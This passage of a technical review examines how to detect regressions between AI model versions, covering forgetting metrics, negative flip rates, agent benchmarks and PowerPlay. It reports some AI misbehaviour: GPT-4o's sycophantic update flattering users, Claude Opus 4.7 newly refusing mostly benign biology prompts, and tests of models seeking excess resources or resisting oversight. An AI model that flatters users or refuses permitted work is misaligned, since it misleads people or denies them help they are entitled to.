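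The developer of a general-purpose assistant usually has none of these for most of what the assistant can do. The assistant may have gradually learned to repair spreadsheet formulas during pre-training, from text that nobody labelled as spreadsheet training. No one tested this ability at the time, so there is no entry R(i,i) to compare with later scores. Users also bring tasks that have no column in the matrix.

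Pre-training can hide forgetting even on tasks in the sequence. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato started with untrained networks, which perform about as well as chance. A language model may already be good at task 3 before it trains on task 1, and training on the first two tasks may damage that ability. Backward transfer uses the score just after training on task 3 as its baseline, so it does not include the earlier damage.

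Researchers can deal with part of this by testing the model before the sequence starts. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) measures forgetting on a sequence of language tasks in the usual way, but also tests the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Its measure of lost general knowledge is A(0) − A(T), the MMLU accuracy of the original model minus the accuracy after all T tasks. In effect, this adds a column for a test outside the sequence and a row for the model before the new training. The measure works regardless of when the model learned the facts, as long as someone tested the original version.

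*GeRe* (2025) also tests models on MMLU after training on a sequence of 15 tasks, and combines MMLU accuracy with average accuracy on the 15 tasks in an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two). The combined score can hide a loss, so checking for regression requires looking at the MMLU result separately. For example, if MMLU accuracy fell from 60% to 55% while average accuracy on the 15 tasks rose from 60% to 75%, the combined score would rise from 60.0 to 63.5.

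### Counting individual answers

A separate MMLU score is still an average, so it can stay constant while a model forgets some facts and learns others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that averaging is the wrong way to measure knowledge, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They test a model on the same questions before and after a stage of training and record the result for each question.

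Their forgetting measure, F, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, the same negative flip rate that engineers use to compare released versions. They call the share that go from wrong to right "backward transfer", but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use that term for a measure in which gains and losses cancel out.

Their tests are multiple-choice, so some right answers are lucky guesses, and a lucky guess that later goes wrong looks like forgetting. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there is on average one lucky one. If accuracy is a before training, the share of questions that the model got right by luck is therefore

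x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

They estimate the share of questions that went from right to wrong by chance as x × (1 − b), where b is the accuracy after training. They then subtract this estimate from F and set any negative result to zero.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and no question goes from wrong to right, so F is 10%. The share of lucky guesses before training is 20%/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, and subtracting that from F gives a corrected figure of 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from its formula.) Harmon and colleagues also calculate a ceiling, the share of questions that the model could answer without guessing before training. This is (ka − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and a is the accuracy before training. In the example the ceiling is 73.3%, and 8% is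 about 11% of that, so the model forgot about 11% of what it could have forgotten.

The correction can be too small even if its assumption about how the model guesses is right. The formula uses the error rate across all questions, but the model is more likely than average to get a question wrong after training if it had to guess the answer before. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the other 40%, with four options each. It gets 10% of all questions right by luck, for an accuracy of 70%. If training leaves its knowledge unchanged and it guesses again, it will get three-quarters of that 10% wrong, so F is 7.5%. The formula subtracts only 10% × 30% = 3%, so the remaining 4.5% is wrongly counted as forgetting.

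Real models may repeat their guesses, which would make this error smaller. One of the trained models in the study, INTELLECT-2, seems to have changed very little from its starting point, and its corrected figures were 1.3% lost and 1.4% gained. This suggests that random variation alone does not explain losses of 10% or more, but it could explain small differences between models. Running the unchanged model twice would give a direct estimate of the background rate.

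### What Harmon and colleagues found

The study tests nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, which divide into almost 100 subjects. The benchmarks include MMLU, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and tests of common sense. The training includes continued pre-training on code or mathematics, *instruction tuning* and *reasoning training*. Instruction tuning teaches a *base model*, which has only had pre-training, to follow requests. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives the range of overall results across models, corrected for guessing, as a share of all questions.

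| Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of base models | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of instruction-tuned models, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of instruction-tuned models, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

During instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 6.7% of answers and gained 8.2%. The update therefore passes if non-regression means that average performance doesn't fall, but fails if it means that no answer is lost.

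The losses and gains also occurred in different subjects. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained from the same base model, gained 22.5% of answers in mathematics and lost only 1.5%. In the category Harmon and colleagues call "culture", it gained 2.9% and lost 15.7%. Other models also had large losses in this category. But it contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

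Larger models usually forgot less. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of reasoning training with large datasets, although breadth of data seemed to help. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, lost 28.8% of answers out of a possible 54.5%, more than half of those it had previously got right. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a broader mix, lost 2.9%. These models also differ in size and starting point, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Averaging a model's parameters from before and after training, a remedy recommended in some earlier work, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

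Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting overall than most of the continual-learning studies they reviewed. Those studies often train a model on a few narrow tasks in sequence, whereas developers of widely used models tend to train on broad mixtures of data. The forgetting rate on a typical benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will forget after an ordinary product update. How far the new training data differ from the old tasks may be a better guide.

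Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure may record a loss of access to knowledge rather than a loss of the knowledge itself. Some models trained on code, for example, put their answers inside Python programs, where the grader could not easily find them. Others gave a number when the instructions asked for the letter of an option. The Qwen2.5-Math model that lost 21.4% of answers sometimes produced random text in several languages. Forgetting in code models appeared large when Harmon and colleagues used a chat-style prompt with no examples, but much smaller when they first showed the models a few worked examples.

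Their results are therefore best understood as losses under one reasonable set of prompts. The study tried to suit the prompts to each model, using worked examples for base models and plain instructions for instruction-tuned ones. This is harder for some behaviours. Harmon and colleagues excluded two benchmarks, on truthfulness and safety, from comparisons involving a base model because worked examples would have influenced the behaviour these benchmarks measure.

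The main advantage of this method for checking an update is that it does not require a specific point at which the system learned each task. A tester needs only the predecessor, the successor and a set of questions with known answers. Like any finite test, though, the method provides no information about tasks outside the benchmarks.

### Agents that learn from a stream of tasks

An agent built on a language model can learn without changing the model's parameters, for example by saving notes, past attempts or reusable procedures. Later notes can interfere with earlier skills, so researchers have adapted the measures of forgetting to these agents.

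*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines "capability erosion" as an increase in an agent's average error on earlier kinds of task, compared with the version just before an update. This is close to the average reading of non-regression with a margin of zero. In one experiment, the researchers started with a *workflow*, a set of prompts and steps, that suited simple customer-service tasks. Another model, GPT-5.1, repeatedly revised the workflow to improve its performance on complex tasks. The researchers then retested it on the simple ones.

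With no constraint on the revisions, the final workflow solved 41.8% of the simple tasks and 23.9% of the complex ones. When the revisions had to respect features of the original workflow, such as its core objectives and output rules, it solved 52.8% and 33.4%. The unconstrained workflow had accumulated extra checks that sometimes rejected valid actions. Comparing the two revised workflows shows that the constraint helped, but measuring how much either one lost would require the original workflow's score on the simple tasks.

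Filling in an accuracy matrix takes a lot of computation for agents, since a single task can take many steps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, reduce the computation by retesting only one *probe* task. They test the agent on the probe at the start, let it learn from five helpful tasks, and test it again. The agent then works through 100 more tasks, and they repeat the probe every 6 to 12 tasks. They use 50 such sequences for each condition and run each one five times, with eight agents that all use the same underlying model.

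The choice of baseline can determine whether an agent appears to have improved or forgotten. One agent, which looks up similar past attempts, worked through programming sequences in which most of the later tasks tended to interfere with the probe. Its later attempts at the probe scored 5.1 points higher on average than its first attempt, but 14.9 points lower than its attempt after the five helpful tasks (an average shortfall of 18.1 points, partly offset by an average excess of 3.1). The helpful tasks had therefore raised its score by about 20 points, and it later lost about three-quarters of that gain.

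PATH-Bench also reports a preliminary study in which two orderings of the same tasks produced different rankings of the agents. A forgetting score from one sequence therefore depends partly on the order of its tasks, and an assistant's users will not bring their tasks in the benchmark's order.

Other benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent learns at all. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) covers six domains, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. It measures *gain*, which is an agent's reward with its accumulated experience minus its reward on the same problem without it. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view, achieved 25.4% of the available gain and did better than systems with special memory tools.

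In one benchmark task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, and halfway through, the tables' names and formats change. The agent then has to stop using some of what it has learned. If a tester retested the agent on the original database, a standard forgetting measure could penalise it for adapting correctly. Products have a similar problem, because an updated assistant should stop giving advice based on a tax rule that no longer applies. Testers need a way to retire such tasks from the baseline record, ideally before anyone sees the successor's results.

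These benchmarks are of limited use for detecting regressions because of how their tasks are selected. PATH-Bench excludes tasks that strong models already solve, and Asawa and colleagues require every system's initial performance to be well below the maximum. This leaves room to measure learning, but users are most likely to depend on the tasks that a predecessor already does reliably, and an agent could get worse at those without any effect on its score.

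*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) does test agents outside the stream, although for a different purpose. Agents work through 200 grid puzzles of 25 types. Each type returns several times with a new puzzle, so remembering an old answer does not help. The researchers then freeze the agent and give it 100 new puzzles of the familiar types and 100 of types it has never seen. The penalty is one point for each wrong attempt or requested example and 16 for failing a puzzle. The researchers report how much the agent's accumulated learning reduces this penalty, compared with the same agent without that learning.

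When one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained during the stream to imitate a stronger model, it saved 57% of the cost on familiar types of puzzle and 29% on unfamiliar ones. When it instead stored a program for each type, it saved 65% on familiar types, but the 3% saving on unfamiliar types was too small to distinguish from zero.

The puzzles of unfamiliar types let a tester compare the agent's performance before and after the stream on tasks outside it, and a negative saving would mean that the agent had become worse at them on average. But these tasks are still grid puzzles. To find out whether the training had damaged Qwen3.5-9B's ability to translate or write programs, a tester would need to measure those abilities before and after the stream, as the studies that retest MMLU do for exam knowledge.

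## What do comparisons between released model versions show?

Anyone who can still run two versions of a released model can compare them on the same graded tasks without knowing how the developer trained either one. These comparisons are the best public evidence on how often ordinary updates break things that used to work.

### The negative flip rate

Suppose a test has N items, of which K are kept (both versions get them right) and L are lost (only the old version does). The *negative flip rate* is the share of all items that are lost:

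NFR = L/N

A related measure divides by the items that the old version got right:

loss share = L/(K + L)

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the successor failed 60 of the 700 that the predecessor had solved, so the negative flip rate is 6.0% and the loss share is 8.6%. The negative flip rate equals the loss share multiplied by the predecessor's accuracy, so it can never exceed that accuracy. If the predecessor was weak, the negative flip rate will therefore be low even if the successor fails most of the tasks its predecessor solved. The strict reading of non-regression concerns only tasks that the predecessor solved, so the loss share is more relevant.

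Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers in 2021, and Xie and colleagues studied the same problem in language tasks that year. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues extended the measure to tasks where a model writes text. They examined four updates to small open-weight models, training an *adapter* (a small set of extra parameters) for each version on the same task data and then comparing the adapted models. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the loss share calculated from their figures.

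| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flip rate | Loss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% |

Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that updates with smaller overall gains cause more negative flips. The negative flip rates in the table fit this pattern perfectly, but the loss shares don't. The update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 had the largest gain, but it also lost the largest share of the problems its predecessor could solve. Phi 1 solved so few problems that some of its successes may have been luck, but the update's negative flip rate was low mainly because Phi 1 had few correct answers that the update could get wrong.

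On two multiple-choice tests, the updates that barely changed accuracy lost the most previously correct answers by either measure. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, Llama's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right.

Echterhoff and colleagues also report negative flip rates above 60% for some updates, but these are not comparable with the figures above. The highest rates in their tables are for dialogue summaries, where any fall in ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, counts as a negative flip. If two systems are equally good, each will score lower than the other on about half the items. Llama 2's summaries scored almost the same on average as Llama 1's (32.3 and 32.1), and its negative flip rate was 49%, about the rate expected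 if quality had not changed.

Another of their measures counts every item that the new version answers wrongly and differently from the old version, so it adds cases where one wrong answer replaces another. These cases can matter because users learn to work around a model's usual mistakes and may be unprepared for a new one.

To reduce negative flips, they trained the new adapter further. It learned to imitate the new model on tokens it predicted correctly and the old model on the rest. For the Llama update, this cut the negative flip rate on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose, to 79.5%, so part of the reduction came from the model making fewer mistakes overall.

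### Changing the model but not the prompt

Many developers use language models as graders, and those models receive updates too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tests whether a grading prompt still works after the model behind it changes. The researchers had 23 versions from six families of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models rate, from 0 to 3, how relevant passages were to search queries. They compared these ratings with human ones in two public datasets from 2019 and 2020.

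They used two prompts. UMBRELA has the grader rate a passage directly. EXAM uses a list of questions that a relevant passage should answer, and bases the rating on how well the passage answers each one. The researchers kept this list fixed within each family so that only the grader changed.

Newer versions were not consistently better, and the same replacement could raise or lower performance depending on the prompt. With the direct prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with the human ratings from 55.8% to 35.6% on the 2019 data. With the question-based prompt, it raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. The pattern was the same on the 2020 data, although the gain with the question-based prompt was only 1 point.

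The study also counts individual losses. Its text describes the loss from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini as 28.0% of the older model's correct ratings, but its results imply that the figure is a share of all ratings. Losing 28.0% of the correct ratings could have lowered agreement by at most 17 points, yet agreement fell by more than 20 on both datasets. The figures for Llama also fit a share of all ratings. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 loses 6.7%, and moving back loses 21.8%. The difference of 15.1 points lies between the gains in agreement on the two datasets (13.0 and 16.9 points), as expected if both figures are shares of all ratings.

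The next table therefore gives loss shares estimated by treating the published figures for the direct prompt as negative flip rates. The estimates are ranges because the older model's accuracy differed between the two datasets.

| Update | Negative flip rate | Estimated loss share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 46–50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 22.6% | 38–39% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 (8B) | 6.7% | 28–29% |
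| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% | 10–12% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 4–5% |

The Llama and Flash Lite updates have similar negative flip rates, but the Llama update got wrong more than a quarter of the ratings its predecessor got right, while the Flash Lite update got wrong about a tenth. Both updates improved average agreement. The smallest loss came from a minor update to Gemini Flash, one of several that Google released within a few months in 2026.

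To check for noise, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab ran each Gemini Flash version three times on the 2019 data. Overall agreement hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the changes in average agreement are real, but weaker evidence about individual ratings, because gains and losses between runs can cancel out in the average. Some of the 2.3% lost between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash could therefore be variation between runs. Such variation cannot explain the large losses from GPT-5 Mini, because average agreement itself fell by over 20 points.

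### A large drop hidden in an average

Relevance ratings can be compared with human answers, but people often disagree about what a good emotional support reply is. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models on emotional support in short conversations with a simulated user. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. One of these, *advice restraint*, measures whether a model holds back from giving advice when someone mainly wants to be heard.

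From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points across 26 shared scenarios (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). It was the only drop of more than 1 point among 26 version changes. The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32 points, partly because a drop of 2.44 points on one dimension lowers that average by just 0.27. A developer who tolerated a loss of half a point on the average would have approved the update.

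The researchers then told GPT-5 to listen and reflect, and to give advice only if asked. Its restraint score rose from 5.91 to 9.32, higher than GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. The update had therefore preserved the ability but made the model less likely to use it without being told to.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Two judges from other developers gave GPT-5's original replies 8.1 to 8.5 instead of 5.91, and measured only about half as much improvement from the instruction. A simpler piece of evidence that the behaviour changed is that phrases typical of unsolicited advice appeared in 35% of GPT-5's turns and 18% of GPT-4.1's. It is harder to establish whether users were worse off, because the correlation between the judges' scores and participants' own ratings was only about 0.40 on a set of real support conversations.

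The number of shared scenarios also matters. When Huang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 on the same 30 scenarios, advice restraint rose by 0.30 points. The other eight dimensions also improved, and the overall average rose by 0.21. A comparison on only a few scenarios could have shown a drop in restraint instead.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. For the previous update, from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the study reports a drop of 0.47 points over 19 scenarios, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.87. This implies that the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.85 across scenarios. With the same spread, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points for an average over four scenarios and about 0.3 for an average over 30. If the true change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 was a gain of 0.30, a test on four scenarios would still show a drop about a quarter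 of the time. Even on 30 scenarios, a gain of 0.30 is only about as large as the margin of error, so the safer conclusion is that restraint did not get noticeably worse.

A tester who can still run the old model can add scenarios to find out whether an apparent drop in performance is due to chance in sampling. Nobody can find this out if the developer has withdrawn the old model and the baseline record has results from only four scenarios.

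### How often a model disagrees with itself

A test can show negative flips even if the model has not changed. Suppose a model always solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 200 half the time. It solves about 700 tasks on every run, but between any two runs, about 50 tasks go from right to wrong and another 50 go from wrong to right. The negative flip rate is about 5%, and the loss share is about 7%.

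Testers can measure this background rate with a *same-version control*, running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs. If the control shows 50 losses, an update that shows 60 has probably caused few real losses, but noise explains only a small part of the losses in an update that shows 200. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that the 2023 study of ChatGPT's changes included an early version of this check, in which 2.8% of a model's answers differed between the two runs in one case and 7.0% in another.

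The control should run close in time to the comparison. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test with 30 flawed engineering problems that a model should reject. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7. In a later run, Opus 5 rejected only 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, so Opus 5's large lead had almost vanished. The data cannot show whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving as Opus 5 or whether the model varies more than the first three runs suggested.

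Other changes are much larger than the background variation. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested the same 141 prompts about biological research five times on each of three versions of Claude Opus. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on whether to refuse in only 6 of 703 matched trials, three in each direction. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. The benchmark classes 21 of these 23 as benign.

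Comparing Opus 4.5 with 4.6 suggests that repeated runs on these prompts give very similar results, although it is not strictly a same-version control. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain 23 changes in the same direction. Because of the new refusals, a biologist with a harmless question can no longer get an answer, even if Opus 4.7 is capable of giving one.

### Telling real changes from noise on single items

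A same-version control shows how many flips to expect by chance but not which ones are real. For that, a tester has to run each item several times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, does this with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. He asked each model 2,000 exam questions ten times. For each question,

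RCI = (p₂ − p₁)/S

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, and S is the standard error of the difference. He counts values above 1.96 as reliable improvements and values below −1.96 as reliable deteriorations.

Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. By this test, the new version did better on 306 questions and worse on 254, so performance changed on 28% of the benchmark despite the small net gain. The median change among these 560 questions was 0.90, equivalent to going from nine correct answers out of ten to none. The new version did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law. Cacioli also found gains and losses in the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, but the paper gives conflicting totals for the changed questions (591 and 426).

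The index probably counts too many changes as reliable. S is an average for the whole benchmark, and it is small because the models answer most questions either always right or always wrong, so a change of two answers in ten is enough to count. But if a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers from that same model will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. Such chance differences cannot account for most of the Qwen changes, since 84% of them were at least four answers in ten, but they make the smaller changes doubtful.

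Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes would arise by chance. The 254 Qwen deteriorations did not exceed the resulting threshold of 299. But tossing a coin to decide whether each of the 560 changes is an improvement or a deterioration gives almost exactly the same threshold, so the check seems to test whether the changes favour one direction, not whether they are larger than noise. Comparing two separate sets of ten answers to each question from the same model would test for noise directly.

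For the Llama update, he compared the index with ordinary testing, where each model answers once with randomness turned off. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change over repeated runs. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index counted as changed (42%). Some of the 179 may be false alarms from the index, but a model can become much less reliable at a question without changing its most likely answer. For example, a single run may well miss a drop from nine correct answers in ten to six.

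### Calibrating the test before using it

Kaplan first measures the precision of his test, which concerns a model's *disposition*, such as whether it accepts human oversight or seeks more resources than a task needs. The main sets have 30 questions each, in six wordings, and every model answers everything twice. On the questions about seeking resources, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance.

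He then calculates the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. This is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the usual significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. For one comparison using Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning on, the smallest detectable change was 3.2 points. With reasoning off, a similar comparison could detect only changes of about 8 points or more, because the answers varied more. Halving these figures would require four times as many questions. A result of "no change" from such a test means any change is probably smaller than some stated amount.

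To check that the test could detect real changes, Kaplan trained models on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. When 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen's rate of acceptable answers about seeking resources fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, too little to distinguish from noise. With reasoning off, the same trained model's rate fell by 30.4 points. A precise test with reasoning on had missed the large drop with reasoning off, so anyone who lets users switch reasoning off needs to test both settings. Kaplan's test measures behaviour rather than skill, but the same checks would work for a test of whether a model can still do a task.

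### Finding out what caused a flip

Even a repeatable negative flip may come from the test rather than the model. Huo, Wan and colleagues show this in *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), using models that judge which of two videos is physically possible. They run each test in four configurations, which differ in settings such as video length, and count how many give the right answer. If a revision lowers that number, they call the result "a signal to inspect, not proof of a fault".

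The method was applied to two revisions of the test harness for a video model, V-JEPA 2, while the model itself stayed the same. The first revision fixed a bug in how the harness calculated scores. Accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but the outcome changed on 11 of 506 tests, with 6 improving and 5 getting worse. A tester who did not know about the fix could have mistaken those 5 for lost abilities.

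The second revision changed how much of each video the model saw at once. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, yet the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because the calculation leaves out ties, where two configurations give the right answer and two give the wrong one, and there were more ties after the revision. The outcome changed on 214 tests. In 43 of the tests that got worse, the majority answer stayed the same, so counting ordinary negative flips would have missed them. Huo and colleagues designed this check after seeing both revisions, so the results illustrate its use but do not show how reliably it finds faults.

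Testers cannot always change the model without changing something else. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 with earlier models as coding agents. Because Anthropic's interface had changed, the researchers had to run Opus 4.7 with a newer version of the coding tool and a different reasoning mode. Opus 4.7 asked more clarifying questions before writing code, but the model, the tool or the reasoning mode could have caused this, and the researchers draw no conclusion about the model alone.

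Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab looked for causes by having Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new models' written reasoning. With the question-based prompt, it classified 18.3% of the losses as correct reasoning followed by a rating that contradicted it. With the direct prompt, the most common problem (31.3%) was giving too much weight to a single keyword or detail. These two problems need different fixes. The percentages are rough, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the models studied and the researchers checked only 50 of its diagnoses by hand.

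### Regressions that reached users

Developers test models extensively before release, but they still miss some regressions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI described its pre-release testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had run safety tests and automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, general usefulness and other areas, and had tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

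OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the update was a regression on the commitment reading. The company had no test for this commitment. The trial with users was also poorly suited to finding the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If people tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will also do well in a trial that measures their approval.

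A service can also get worse when its developer did not mean to change the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the worse answers some Claude users received in August and early September of that year to three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, sometimes excluded the most likely next token from the options.

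Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and tried them on a small group of users first. It said its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes one wrong token can notice and fix it, so it may still pass a test that grades only the final program, even though a person reading the answer sees the mistake.

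The bugs also affected different hardware at different rates, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Testing a model before release cannot detect a fault that appears later on some servers. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

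## Is a list of tasks the earlier version solved enough?

OpenAI released a sycophantic model partly because none of its release tests covered sycophancy. A developer who misses a regression can add a permanent test for it. The developer could go further by recording every task the system has ever solved and rejecting any update that fails one of them. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) turns this idea into a complete method. It trains a problem solver, such as a program or a neural network, that invents its own tasks and learns them one at a time without forgetting how to solve earlier ones.

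### How PowerPlay works

PowerPlay starts with some initial solver and an empty list of tasks. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Invent a task.
2. Modify the current solver to produce a candidate.
3. Show that the current solver fails the new task, and that the candidate solves both the new task and every task on the list.

If the third step fails or takes too long, PowerPlay tries another combination of task and modification. If the step succeeds, PowerPlay replaces the current solver with the candidate and adds the new task to the list. Every accepted update therefore satisfies the strict reading of non-regression for the tasks on the list.

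Each entry has an identifier that specifies the task and a fixed procedure for deciding whether the solver succeeded. For recognising patterns, Schmidhuber writes an entry as (I, O, t, n). The solver has to read the input I, produce the output O and stop within t steps, using code shorter than n bits. For a task with many actions, such as moving a robot arm, a test program replaces O. It examines a recording of the whole attempt and might check that the arm reached its target without hitting anything.

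Because the limits are part of the task, solving an old task faster counts as solving a new one. Suppose the solver takes 80 steps to classify an image and a modification reduces this to 40. PowerPlay can then add an entry with a limit of 50 steps, which every later solver has to meet. A successor that gives the right answer in 60 steps would count as a regression. Schmidhuber suggests setting a minimum size for these improvements so that the list doesn't fill up with tiny ones.

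### Retesting only the affected tasks

The simplest way to do the third step is to rerun the whole list for every candidate, which takes longer as the list grows. Schmidhuber proposes recording which tasks use each component of the solver, such as a piece of code or a connection in a neural network. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 use component A, tasks 2 and 3 use component B, and task 4 uses only component C. After a change to A and B, PowerPlay retests tasks 1, 2 and 3. It can skip task 4 because the solver will carry out exactly the same steps on it as before.

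PowerPlay can also freeze every component that a listed task uses and only add new components. If each task's identifier always calls the same frozen code, the old tasks need no retesting. But in the simplest version of this scheme, the solver needs new code for every task, even one that its existing code could handle.

*First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested component tracking on a small neural network that moved a simulated eye over a photograph. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 340 self-generated tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills, and the rest simplified the network or reduced the computation it needed. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task, but learning a new skill changed only 2.9 on average. PowerPlay favours small changes because it can check them quickly, so the time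 needed to learn a skill does not have to grow in proportion to the list of learned tasks.

The saving disappears if every task uses the same components. Even in this network, once it had learned 50 skills, they all shared 110 connections, so changing any of those meant retesting every skill. A dense language model passes each input through nearly all its parameters, so tracking which ones each task uses would save almost no retesting.

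Tracking is more promising for an agent that keeps its skills in separate files of instructions. But adding a file can affect tasks that never use it. Pu and colleagues cite research in which an agent had more trouble retrieving the right skill as its collection grew. A record of which files each task used would not reveal this problem.

### Weaker rules

PowerPlay's strict rule suits a solver that always behaves the same way. Suppose instead that a language model succeeds at each listed task 99% of the time and a tester runs each task once. With 100 tasks, an unchanged copy of the model would pass all of them only 37% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, it would do so about once in 23,000 tries, so the strict rule would reject almost every update.

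Schmidhuber describes two weaker rules. The first compares the total cost of solving the tasks:

Cost = L + α × Σ [t(T) − r(T)]

L is the size of the solver, t(T) is the time it takes on task T, r(T) is the reward for solving T, and α sets the importance of time relative to size. A failed task counts as taking the maximum time allowed. PowerPlay accepts an update if it lowers the total cost, including the cost of the new task, by more than a chosen amount.

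This rule can accept a successor that has lost an old skill but gained a new one. Suppose a failed task counts as the maximum time of 100 steps, and both tasks carry the same reward. The predecessor solves the old task in 10 steps and fails the new one, for a total of 110. The successor fails the old task and solves the new one in 5 steps, for a total of 105. If nothing else changes and the required saving is small enough, the successor replaces the predecessor. The rule protects a kind of average, so it does little to protect someone who needs the old task.

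The second rule accepts an update if the probability that the updated system has forgotten any listed solution is below some threshold. Schmidhuber leaves open how to estimate that probability, a problem that acceptance gates based on hypothesis tests are meant to solve.

### Skills that are not on the list

Under the strict rule, PowerPlay's guarantee is exact for the tasks on the list but does not cover others. Schmidhuber points out that a solver that learns a few tasks usually becomes able to do many more that nobody has tested. Someone who relied on the solver might value those as much as the listed ones.

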